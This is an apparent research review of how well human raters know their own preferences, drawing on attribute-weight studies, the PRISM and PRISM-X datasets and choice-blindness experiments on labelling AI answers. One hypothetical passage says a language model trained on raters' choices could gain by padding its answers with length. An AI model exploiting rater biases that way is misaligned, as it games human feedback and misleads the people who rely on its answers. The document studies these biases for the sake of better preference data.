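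Two sets of weights can correlate perfectly and still differ greatly in size. John and Edwards give the example of one person who weights two attributes at 0.9999 and 0.0001 and another who weights them at 0.5001 and 0.4999. The two sets correlate perfectly, although the first person almost ignores the second attribute and the other person counts both almost equally. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between stated and fitted weights, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was about 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films, so participants were roughly right about the sizes of their weights as well as the pattern.

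Reports of method were much less accurate than reports of weights. Guessing would have produced the right method about one time in six. Participants did two to three times better than that, but most still got at least one shortcut wrong. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted who would do well, including how much insight people believed they had into themselves, as measured by questionnaires. A developer therefore probably couldn't identify the raters who report accurately by asking them how self-aware they are.

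### What observers and experts expected

Morris and colleagues tested whether participants knew more about how they chose than an outsider could work out. New participants each watched all 100 choices made by one of the original participants, pressed the same buttons, and earned a bonus for accurately reporting that person's weights and method. This is a harder comparison than the one Nisbett and Bellows made, because the observers in that study had seen none of the judgments they were guessing about.

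The people who had made the choices still did better. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes (where observers averaged roughly 0.63) and 0.25 higher for films (roughly 0.32). The choosers had no bonus for accuracy, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the observers' disadvantage.

This is good evidence of private knowledge, but that knowledge does not necessarily come from observing a choice as it happens. Someone who has always hated traffic noise can report from memory that they weigh traffic heavily. Morris and colleagues doubt that memory explains the whole advantage, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they do not claim to have ruled it out. Participants may also have settled on a rule early, such as "quiet street first, then size", and remembered it. The labelled table and the mandatory seven-second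 wait before every choice make that easy. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own intentions, so accurate reports of a deliberate rule would not contradict their theory.

The results surprised specialists. Before seeing them, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the home studies. Only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts underestimated how well people can say which listed attributes they cared about, but they predicted almost exactly how many participants would report the right method (36%), so they were not sceptical about every kind of self-report.

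### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Morris and colleagues assumed that each person kept the same weights throughout the session. Developers make a similar assumption when they collect preferences once and train a model on them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Researchers have proposed using this kind of feedback for AI systems that help allocate kidneys. Participants saw eight features of each patient, including the years of life the transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes.

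Each session had 60 comparisons, and people could take part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients in a new order each time. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated comparison departed from the person's usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. People were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured one patient, and less so when the features were evenly split. In one of the lopsided pairs, patient A would gain five more years of life, but patient B was ahead on all seven other features.

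People can change their answers without changing their weights. In the choice model above, someone whose weights give patient A a 90% chance of being chosen will still pick patient B one time in ten. To look for changes in the weights themselves, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often that person's models made the same predictions. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. The most changeable participants weighted the features noticeably differently from one session to the next, while some others kept similar weights but varied in their answers to the repeated comparisons. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and weights were both unstable than for people whose answers and weights were both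 stable.

Participants who finished all five sessions scored and ranked the features by influence and could describe their strategy in words. In an appendix, Keswani and colleagues compare these reports with each feature's importance in models fitted to the participants' choices. They measured importance with Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs. The scores differed most from this measure among the people whose answers were most consistent. These people relied on very few features but reported that more had mattered, which looks like the long-observed tendency to overstate minor cues.

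The finding is tentative, because the difference between groups was only borderline significant for the scores and disappeared for the rankings and the written strategies. The consistent participants had also used fewer features as the sessions went on, so anyone who answered with the first session in mind would have named features they no longer used. And because the appendix reports distances between profiles while Morris and colleagues report correlations, the results can't be compared to see whether people know their weights better for homes than for kidneys. Still, the finding gives developers a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of self-insight, since a rater who gives the same verdict every time may still misdescribe how they reached it.

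### Listed and unlisted cues

If raters of AI outputs knew their cue weights as well as Morris's participants did, developers could learn most of what they need by asking them. Morris and colleagues are cautious about extending their result that far, because real choices are rarely presented as tables of attributes, and they think it plausible that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when the attribute is less explicit.

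A rater comparing two free-text answers, as raters in PRISM did, has no table of attributes. To report that length mattered, the rater must first think of length as a possible influence, while someone choosing a home only has to put a number next to "size". Morris and colleagues asked participants to describe their choices in their own words before showing them the list, but have not analysed those answers in this work. The high correlations therefore measure how accurately people can report the influence of listed attributes, not how many they would have named without a list.

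The table also removes the step from cue to perceived attribute, because a participant who reads that a kitchen is good doesn't have to judge it. Someone rating free text has to infer accuracy from cues, and may not know which cues they used. Rating forms with separate scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness make the task more like choosing a home, but only after the rater has assigned the scores. Raters who use such a form may be able to say how they combined the scores into an overall verdict, but this doesn't show that they know which cues in the text led them to those scores.

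Position is a good example of an unlisted cue, and the design of the home and film studies mostly hid its influence. Morris and colleagues shuffled which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, which were sensible precautions in a study of attribute weights. But position was not in the fitted models or on the list that participants rated. A participant could have had a moderate bias towards the left without knowing it, and the correlation would still have been close to 1 if they reported all nine listed weights accurately.

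Cues in text also tend to occur together. In AI answers, length usually comes with more detail, caveats and formatting. Keswani and colleagues, by contrast, drew the features of most patients independently, so a patient with more dependents was no more likely to have waited longer. The film study used the most natural material of these experiments, because its attributes came from users' ratings of real films, and a film with a good plot may well have good dialogue too. It also produced the lowest correlations, even without the participants who chose by a single attribute. Participants may have known less about how they chose films, but overlapping attributes would also make the fitted weights less certain, so an accurate self-report would appear inaccurate.

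Overlap can also make a report look better than it is. Suppose a rater's choices really follow

logit P(A) = 1.0 × accuracy difference + 0.5 × completeness difference + 0.8 × length difference

and the analyst's list has only accuracy and completeness on it. Suppose also that length has nothing to do with accuracy, but rises by half a unit on average for each extra unit of completeness. The analyst's model will then credit completeness with much of the effect of length, and its fitted weight will be about nine-tenths of the weight for accuracy (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9). If the rater says that completeness matters almost as much as accuracy, the stated and fitted weights will agree almost perfectly. Yet the rater has overstated completeness and left out length, and a language model trained on those choices could still gain by padding its answers.

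Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that could detect this kind of ignorance. Researchers would add an influence that people are unlikely to predict, such as a subtle visual cue known to shift choices, and ask participants how their choices had changed. In a version for AI outputs, raters would need to say what had influenced them before they saw any list of possible influences.

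## Stated priorities and actual ratings in the PRISM dataset

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In late 2023, these raters said what they wanted from AI answers and then scored ordinary text, with no table of attributes to guide them.

Each rater began with a survey, using sliders to show, for example, how strongly they agreed that it is important for an AI model to produce "factual and informative responses". Seven of the surveyed attributes came up again later: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with the rater's own values.

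Each rater then held about six conversations on subjects of their choice, some deliberately controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. Afterwards, the rater judged how well the best opening answer had done on the seven attributes and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it. The rater also wrote a comment on the whole conversation.

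Kirk and colleagues noticed that the reasons raters gave for their choices correlated only weakly with the priorities they had stated in the survey. They suggested that raters may struggle to say in general terms what they want, may say what they think the researchers hope to hear, or may care about safety but never have a conversation in which it matters. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published an analysis that compared raters' stated priorities with the scores they gave, covering 1,396 raters and 29,347 opening answers.

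### Cues that went with higher scores

Chen and colleagues compared each answer only with other answers to the same message, so a generous rater or an easy question could not distort the result. They also adjusted for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. They measured twelve cues in the text, of which seven were proxies for the surveyed attributes and five had no counterpart in the survey. The table shows how many points a score rose or fell when a cue increased by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the cue typically varies among answers to the same message.

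| Cue | Surveyed attribute it stands for | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the request | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Absence of cut-offs, repetition and similar defects | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater's self-description | Fit with own values | +0.83 |
| Phrases that introduce other viewpoints | Diversity of viewpoints | +0.65 |
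| Positive sentiment | None | +0.19 |
| Praise and validation phrases | None | +0.09 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | +0.05 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, although Kirk and colleagues had tried to stop it from affecting the ratings by telling the models to write about 50 words. The median answer in the analysis had 57 words, so raters were responding to differences of perhaps a sentence or two. Caution phrases, such as advice to consult a professional, had almost no effect on the ratings, even though raters had scored the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

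These weights are associations, and the weight for length probably reflects some real differences in content, since a longer answer can cover more. Most of the variation in ratings also remains unexplained. The typical gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers in a conversation was 52 points. The model that wrote an answer and where the answer appeared accounted for about 20% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve cues raised this to about 26%.

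The weights also changed with the request. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones, and it also counted for more when the rater's own message was long. Raters penalised refusals about half as much on controversial subjects, perhaps because they could see why a model might decline to take sides.

### Three ways to measure an attribute

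If people know what they value, those who give an attribute a high priority should also reward it more when they rate answers. Chen and colleagues tested this with a moderation coefficient, which measures how much a cue's weight changes with a rater's stated priority:

weight for this rater = average weight + moderation coefficient × stated priority

Most raters rated nearly every attribute as important, and factuality and helpfulness both averaged close to 89 out of 100. The researchers therefore measured each priority relative to the rater's other priorities. A value of 1 means the rater placed the attribute one standard deviation above their own average.

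For helpfulness, the moderation coefficient was 0.69, and the average weight on its text proxy, similarity to the request, was 3.69 points. A rater with a priority of 1 would therefore give that cue a weight of about 4.4, and a rater with a priority of −1 about 3.0. If the coefficient were zero, a rater's priority would not help predict the weight.

Of the seven attributes, helpfulness came closest to a clear effect, but its coefficient was not clearly above zero after correction for seven tests. The average coefficient across all seven was 0.09 (standard error 0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25), which is compatible with no average effect but rules out a large one. Randomly matching raters with other people's priorities did about as well as using their own.

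Chen and colleagues also checked whether the text proxies tracked what raters perceived. Most barely did, so the results don't establish that raters are unaware of what they value. The standardised association between caution phrases and perceived safety was −0.01, and the one between numbers or capitalised words and perceived factuality was 0.01. The association between length and perceived factuality was stronger, at 0.09.

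The researchers therefore measured each attribute in two more ways. One was a lens composite, named after the lens model of judgment. It combines all twelve cues, giving more weight to those that best predict raters' perceptions of the attribute. A response's length can therefore raise its lens composite score for factuality.

The other measure, an aggregate profile, is the average of other raters' perceptions of the model that wrote the answer. If other people found a model's answers safe, every answer from that model gets the same high value for safety, whatever its text. The researchers built these profiles from half of the raters and tested them on the other half, so nobody's own perceptions could help to predict their scores. They also removed the part of each perception that the rater's own priorities predicted, in case people who care about safety tend to see more of it.

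| How the attribute was measured | Average moderation coefficient, each measure alone | Average moderation coefficient, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Aggregate profile | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Raters who put a high priority on factuality gave higher scores to models that other people found factual. Models rated well on one attribute usually did well on the others too, so the researchers removed this shared quality from the profiles to check whether raters simply preferred good models in general. The coefficient was still 0.29, more than three times its standard error. When the researchers matched priorities with the wrong attributes, such as a priority on safety with a profile for creativity, the average coefficient fell to −0.06.

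The effect is small in practical terms. A rater whose stated priority is one standard deviation higher gives about one extra point out of 100 for each standard deviation on the profile. The link was strongest for helpfulness and fluency, and there was no clear link for creativity or fit with the rater's values.

### Requests for shorter or longer answers

The survey had no slider for length, but raters could mention it in their comments. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests for shorter or longer answers, such as complaints that an answer was "too long" or lacked detail. They then calculated a net share for each rater, which is the fraction of the rater's other conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the fraction with a request for longer ones.

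The weight on length fell by 6.16 points for each one-unit increase in net share. If a rater held five other conversations and asked for shorter answers in one of them, the net share is 0.2 and the expected weight on length falls from about 5.6 points to 4.3. If the rater instead asked for longer answers in two of the five, the expected weight rises to about 8.0. The relationship was weaker but still clear when only comments from earlier conversations were counted, so it does not depend on raters having scored the answers before commenting.

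When the researchers used both the requests in these comments and the relative priorities to model the weight people gave length, the effect of the requests hardly changed, and the relative priorities added nothing detectable. A developer who wants to know whether someone rewards length would therefore learn more by asking about length, because knowing that the person cares more about factuality than creativity is unlikely to help. Among the raw slider scores, there was one exception that the researchers had not predicted. People who said it was more important for an AI to reflect their values gave length less weight.

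The requests are better evidence of a rater's lasting taste than of insight into a particular judgment. A comment had no detectable relationship with the weight the rater gave to length in that conversation. One possible reason is that when all four answers are equally brief, a rater may ask for more detail, but their scores cannot show a preference for length.

The comments also come fairly close to showing what raters say influenced them when nobody has suggested length first. The rules flagged 24% of raters as requesting longer answers and 7% as requesting shorter ones. An independent coder checked a sample and found that about three-quarters of the flagged requests were real, but that the rules missed roughly four in five of all requests. The true shares are therefore probably higher. We can't infer that the remaining raters were unaware of length, because the researchers asked what would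 have improved the conversation, not what affected the scores.

### The reasons raters gave

After each conversation, raters used sliders to say how much each attribute had mattered in their choice of the best opening answer. Chen and colleagues tested whether these stated reasons followed the text or the raters' perceptions of it. The importance raters gave an attribute was weakly associated with its text proxy (0.03 in standardised units) and with length (0.045), and much more strongly with their own judgment of how well the answer had done on that attribute (about 0.55).

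The reasons also matched specific ratings. For example, someone who said they had chosen an answer for its creativity had usually rated it highly for creativity in particular, not just for everything. The association was weakest for safety, at 0.20. Raters often thought the chosen answer was safe without giving safety as a reason for choosing it, which makes sense if all the answers to a harmless question seemed safe.

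The 0.55 probably overstates how well raters knew their reasons. They filled in both sets of sliders in one sitting, after the whole conversation, and the two sets used nearly the same wording. A rater who had just called an answer factual could easily give that as the reason for choosing it, whether or not factuality had influenced the original score. Raters may also have liked an answer first and seen it as factual afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson's film of the warm and cold instructor suggests.

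A developer who read these reasons would learn which qualities raters saw in the answers, but would have to measure length to find that longer answers tended to score higher.

### Poor measurement or poor self-knowledge?

The results with aggregate profiles are a strong reason not to attribute the near-zero average for text proxies to raters' ignorance of what drives their judgments. The two tests used the same raters, scores and stated priorities, and differed only in how they measured the attributes.

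We should be more careful about concluding that raters understand their own judgments well. An aggregate profile averages many people's perceptions, which removes much of the noise that would otherwise tend to push a moderation coefficient towards zero. The lens composites were closer to the actual text, but they predicted new perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12. Some of the profiles' advantage may therefore come from their reliability. Every answer from a model also gets the same profile, so the result does not show that someone who values factuality can pick out the more factual of two particular answers.

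PRISM also can't show whether raters would deny that length affected them, because nobody asked them how much it mattered, so there is no stated weight to compare with the fitted one. The dataset shows that length went with higher scores and that the seven priorities mostly did not reveal this. It is unknown whether raters would have given length a sensible weight if it had been on the list, as people did with the size of a home.

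Chen and colleagues planned the test of text proxies in advance but added the comparison of the three measures and the analysis of comments later, so the findings from those later analyses need confirmation in new data. The models are also old. An output limit cut off more than one in eight of the analysed answers mid-sentence, which rarely happens with current assistants, and raters who see several screens of text may well not want longer answers. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary attributes and cues independently and ask people about both before they rate anything.

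Better cues would also help studies of self-insight. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026) describes a method that automatically finds relevant properties of answers, so researchers do not have to guess them in advance. Across seven preference datasets, a small number of properties that people can interpret accounted for most of what the method could predict. A study could replace counts of capital letters with properties like these and ask raters about the same ones.

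### Predicting a rater's next choice

Developers often collect stated preferences because they hope to tailor answers to each person. Chen and colleagues tested how much this would help. They first trained a model on all the raters together, without information about any individual, to predict which of two answers a rater would score higher. In conversations it had not seen, the model was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then added different kinds of personal information.

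| Change to the model | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with the text cues | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, combined with aggregate profiles | +0.02 |
| Reasons from the rater's other conversations | −0.17 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Cue weights fitted to the rater's other scores | −0.02 |
| The rater's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
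| Requests and other concrete comments | +0.13 |
| A more flexible model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Concrete comments were the only personal information that improved predictions by an amount whose confidence interval lay above zero, and they would correct about 13 predictions in 10,000. Even this small gain could be due to chance, because the researchers tried twelve kinds of information without correcting for multiple comparisons. Accuracy improved more than eight times as much when they switched to gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees and can therefore pick up interactions between cues.

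Despite the lack of improvement, the analysis found stable differences in what raters wanted, especially in length. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between raters. If the weights follow a bell curve, roughly one rater in eleven would prefer shorter answers, all else being equal. But the same person's weight also varied by about 0.17 from one conversation to another, and six conversations with four answers each are far too few to separate a person's taste from that variation.

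The researchers confirmed this by estimating each rater's weights separately from two halves of their conversations. The two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulated raters with real, stable differences produced correlations almost as low, so the low correlation reflects the shortage of data more than inconsistency in the raters. Morris and colleagues calculated a self-insight score for each person from 100 choices, but PRISM has too little data per person to do the same. It can only show whether raters who state a priority tend, as a group, to reward it more.

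### Fiction readers and returning raters

*LiteraryTaste*, a dataset of fiction readers, has many more choices per person (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people answered questions about their reading habits and tastes, then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs. Each passage was about 150 words long. Language models wrote some of the passages and human authors wrote the rest. Readers who saw the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, which left plenty of individual taste to predict.

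A model trained on 90 of a reader's own choices predicted the remaining ones with 75.8% accuracy, while the best model based on survey answers reached about 62% for the same readers. The comparison is unfair, so the gap is not strong evidence that people's choices are a much better guide to their taste than their descriptions. The researchers tested the model trained on choices after each of ten rounds of training and kept the round with the best score on the test pairs. Each test had only ten pairs, so picking the best round could have inflated the result a lot.

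A simpler model, which Chung and colleagues did not select in this way, reached about 62% using a reader's own choices. A language model given only the reader's survey answers and demographics reached 61%. These figures suggest that the two kinds of information were about equally useful, but much of the language model's success may have come from predicting what most readers like. Without any information about the readers, it predicted the majority's choices about as well as the best trained model.

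The survey also included questions about qualities that a reader could hardly judge from 150 words, such as a gripping plot or rich characters. Chung and colleagues accept that their questions may not have covered what mattered in the readers' choices. As with the text proxies in PRISM, we can't tell from a weak link between the survey and the choices whether the readers misjudged their own taste.

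Unstable priorities probably don't explain the weak link in PRISM. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) went back to 530 of the original raters in 2025 and showed them the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour that they had written two years earlier. Although most of them now used AI much more often, 92% agreed that the description still reflected what they wanted. People easily agree with their own words, and nearly half of the raters made changes when given the chance, but the changes were usually small. Priorities that last for two years are unlikely to have shifted much in the hour between the PRISM survey and the ratings.

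The returning raters then compared four models without knowing which was which. Kirk and colleagues had trained the first on everyone's PRISM ratings and the second on the same ratings with an added component for each person. The third was a standard model, and the fourth received a written description of the rater. When the raters saw one answer from each, they chose the personally trained model 32% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28%, the standard model 22% and the one with the description 18%. After longer conversations, they scored the personally trained model only about 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than the one trained on everyone's ratings. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that personal information adds little to a good general model.

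The poor result for written descriptions seems to have come largely from length. The model given a description wrote the shortest answers, averaging 262 characters, against 306 for the standard model and 355 for the two trained on ratings. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57, so if two answers were otherwise equally likely to be chosen, one that was 100 characters longer would be chosen 61% of the time. After adjusting for length, the researchers no longer found a clear disadvantage for the model with the description in choices and rankings. Some descriptions contained only demographics, while others also summarised what the rater had said and how they had rated answers in 2023. The model scored 59 out of 100 with the fuller descriptions and 52 with demographics alone, both below the personally trained model's 65.

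Position also had a small effect. Raters ranked the model in the last of the four panels best 28.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This bias toward the rightmost option is much weaker than the one in the stocking experiment.

Some of the difficulty may lie in putting a preference into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI system either by writing a prompt or by making choices. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as the prompt did, and the researchers attribute most of the difference between the methods to people's trouble turning preferences into prompts. Participants also misjudged which method worked better and often chose the less accurate one. Someone who writes a poor description may therefore have a clear preference but fail to express it, without noticing the omission.

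## Raters who defend an answer they did not choose

Researchers usually cannot check a person's explanation of a choice. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden partly got around this by asking people to explain choices they had not made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the person's reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to pass them the rejected photograph instead.

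People objected at once to only 46 of 354 switched photographs, or 13%. The researchers called this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness". Most people went on to explain the choice, and some of their reasons could only have come from the switched photograph, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Others could only have come from the original photograph, such as a smile that was missing from the switched one.

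The detection rate depended on what the researchers counted. After the session they asked increasingly pointed questions, the first of which added only one detection to the original 46. They then described the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the switched photographs. The total reached only 26%, even when they included people who also picked out photographs that had never changed. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a switch.

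How often people notice a switch also varies with the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34% of switches between neutral faces but only 18% of switches between sad ones.

### Real and invented explanations sound alike

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, recorded another 80 people and compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of switched ones. They counted hedges, pauses, laughter, specific nouns, emotional words and some verbal habits that other researchers had linked to lying. When people spoke for up to a minute, their explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns and positive adjectives. Neither difference would be statistically significant after correcting for the more than 30 measures tested, and neither appeared in the 2005 recordings.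 The same kind of word count showed more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations, so the method could detect differences in how people talk.

In a commentary on the paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that the same mental processes may produce both kinds of explanation. This is possible, but similar wording is weak evidence for it. One person may remember liking a woman's eyes and another may invent the reason, and both will say "nice eyes". The comparison is better evidence that a listener can't identify invented explanations by their confidence or detail. A developer who reads raters' justifications can't rely on those signs either.

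### Reversed moral and political opinions

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. When people turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came off, revealing reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked people to read the statements aloud, summarised the position they appeared to have taken and asked them to explain it.

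Participants corrected about 41% of the reversals on the spot, and the total rose to 47% with those where they later claimed to have felt that something was wrong. Most participants (69%) missed at least one of their two reversals. Three independent readers, who did not know the original ratings, agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

Weak opinions explain only part of this. People corrected reversals of strong opinions more often, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. People who described their moral convictions as strong did no better than others.

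Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a much larger version online before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. They moved some of the participants' answers to the other side of the scale, then showed participants their answers and let them ask for changes. Participants let 55% of the 4,848 altered answers stand. They also asked to change about 7% of the unaltered answers, so some apparent detections were probably ordinary changes of mind.

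People who accepted an altered answer still seem to have kept some of their original opinion. Their average confidence in these answers was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength. The researchers also told participants that their answers placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. An earlier Swedish experiment of this kind had shifted people's voting intentions, but this one did not. About 5% of people with altered answers changed their intended vote, compared with 3.9% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may therefore accept a false record of an opinion without giving up the preferences that went with it.

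### Fifty raters and 200 switched answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to preference labelling. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed the rater one answer on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to justify the choice in writing. On four of these ten pages, the answer was the one the rater had rejected. The page did not label it as answer A or B, and raters could not see the two answers side by side again.

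Raters objected to 18 of the 200 switches, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 raters objected to none. Their justifications for switched answers were about as long as those for real choices and took about as long to write.

In one example, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The rater chose an answer that traced the name to Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the answer the rater had not chosen, which described Lucifer itself as a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised this answer as specific and accurate, citing the detail about Lucifer's brightness.

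This rater may well have wanted both answers to be specific and accurate. If so, the rater named a real criterion but supported it with the wrong text. The comparison with the moon and the sun, which the rater credited to the chosen answer, appeared only in the rejected one.

### Justifications that followed the original choice

Wu also sorted the justifications by which answer they described.

| What the rater wrote | Number of 200 | Example |
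|---|---|---|
| An objection to the switch | 18 | The responses might be mixed up |
| Reasons that fit the answer shown | 42 | Praise for a list of steps that only this answer had |
| Reasons that fit the original choice | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus that only the original choice had |
| Generic praise | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

The 69 justifications that fit the original choice show that failing to object to the switch doesn't mean a rater has forgotten that choice. Wu interprets them as implicit memory, in which the original choice still influenced what raters wrote although they could not report the switch. A simpler explanation may be that some raters missed the switch because they didn't read the page. It appeared less than a second after the choice, so they could have still remembered their reason and typed it.

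When raters did not object to a switch, 111 of their justifications were specific enough to trace to one answer, and 62% of those described the answer the rater had actually chosen. Raters did not detect 91% of the switches, but that figure greatly overstates how often they demonstrably based their reasons on the wrong answer, which they did on 21% of the switched pages. The generic justifications could have been based on either answer, or neither.

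In an earlier version of the face experiment, Johansson and colleagues used eye tracking to confirm that people looked at the switched face while explaining their choice. Wu did not use eye tracking, and a rater has to read a paragraph to see that it is the wrong one. Eye tracking would show how many of the 69 had read the page.

The sorting is uncertain because two answers to the same question often share content, and language models made the initial classifications. A second round of review moved 13 justifications out of the group judged to fit the answer shown. Wu sorted only the justifications from switched pages, so we do not know how often a justification for a real choice would also have seemed to fit the other answer. A rater who describes the chosen answer correctly may still not have given the real reason for choosing it.

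### People who notice and say nothing

Only an explicit objection counted as detection in Wu's main figure, so a rater who called the displayed answer poor without saying it was the wrong one counted as having missed the switch. Nine raters who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Another 11 had objected at least once, so 40% of raters showed some awareness. Paid raters have reasons not to object. They might blame a software fault or their own mistake, and the page required them to write something before they could continue.

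In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to find out how often people notice a switch without reporting it. In the first, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer. Eight times, the screen showed them the rejected photograph for five seconds before they explained their choice. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the switches and asked them to mark the switched pairs on a sheet showing all 30 pairs. The second experiment used the same procedure with 23 people and black-and-white faces.

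| Material and year | Switches that people reported at the time | Switches reported then or identified later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2005 | 13% | Up to 26% |
| Moral opinions, 2012 | 41% | 47% |
| Colour photographs, 2025 | 56% | 92% |
| Faces, 2025 | 60% | 72% |
| AI answers, 2026 | 9% | Not measured for each switch |

Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the switches they did not report. Most of the evidence comes from the colour photographs, where people later marked 83% of the unreported switches and wrongly marked about 3% of the other pairs. With faces, which the original study used, they marked 29% of the unreported switches and about 9% of the other pairs.

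People who marked a pair later may not have noticed the switch at the time, because once they knew about the manipulation, they could have worked out which pictures they would never have chosen. The test also misses real detections, since people in the face experiment marked only 53% of the switches they had pointed out aloud.

People's own accounts of their silence are more convincing. Ten people in the photograph experiment never reported a switch. Nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. One participant reacted to the first two switches with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", then explained the choices anyway. People who knowingly play along like this are not confabulating, because their explanations are not sincere.

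Grassi and colleagues also measured pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more for switched pictures than for real choices, even when people did not report the switch. This fits the idea that people noticed and kept quiet, but they may also have reacted without being aware of the switch. In the face experiment, pupils widened even for switches that people neither reported nor identified later. Researchers in an earlier eye-tracking study had found a similar effect and attributed it to mental effort. Grassi and colleagues favor awareness because so many of their participants said afterwards that they had noticed.

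The high reporting rates partly reflect how often the experimenters switched the pictures. Half of the pictures that participants had to explain were wrong, and participants became more likely to report a switch as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 participants reported the first switched photograph, although 31 later identified it.

The two teams also define a report differently. Grassi and colleagues included explanations that clearly referred to the original picture, even if the person did not complain. If Wu's team had counted every justification that fit the original choice, its detection rate would have risen from 9% to 43.5%. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, since a rater can describe the original answer without noticing that the page shows a different one.

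Objections are imperfect evidence too. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action. Someone may therefore object to the option they wanted because an action seems to have gone wrong.

Choice blindness in Wu's raters is thus probably real, but its rate is probably below 91%. A follow-up could give raters a button for reporting an error and ask them at the end to identify the switched pages. It should also include raters who saw no switches, to measure how often people report errors that did not happen.

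### Consequences for preference labels

The switches did not change any labels, because raters made all 1,000 choices before the justification page appeared. Wu argues that covert noticing makes no practical difference, because a rater who notices a switch and keeps quiet leaves the same corrupted training signal as one who notices nothing. That would be true if a platform replaced the original label with the answer on the justification page, but ordinary preference labelling does not do this. Wu's separate experiments on reward models tested the effect of deliberately reversed labels, so they do not show how many labels are wrong in practice.

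A switch could still affect later labels if defending an answer changed the rater's preferences. Wu cites studies in which people's later choices moved towards the option they had wrongly accepted, but the Argentine result suggests that this does not always happen with more important decisions.

Wu also treats the raters' low agreement with the HH-RLHF labels as a possible sign of unstable preferences. The raters matched the labels on 56% of pairs, and coin flips would have matched 50%. But the raters and the original labelers were different people, who may have stable preferences that differ or may have found the two answers nearly equal. Measuring instability would require showing the same rater the same pair twice, as Keswani and colleagues did with kidney patients.

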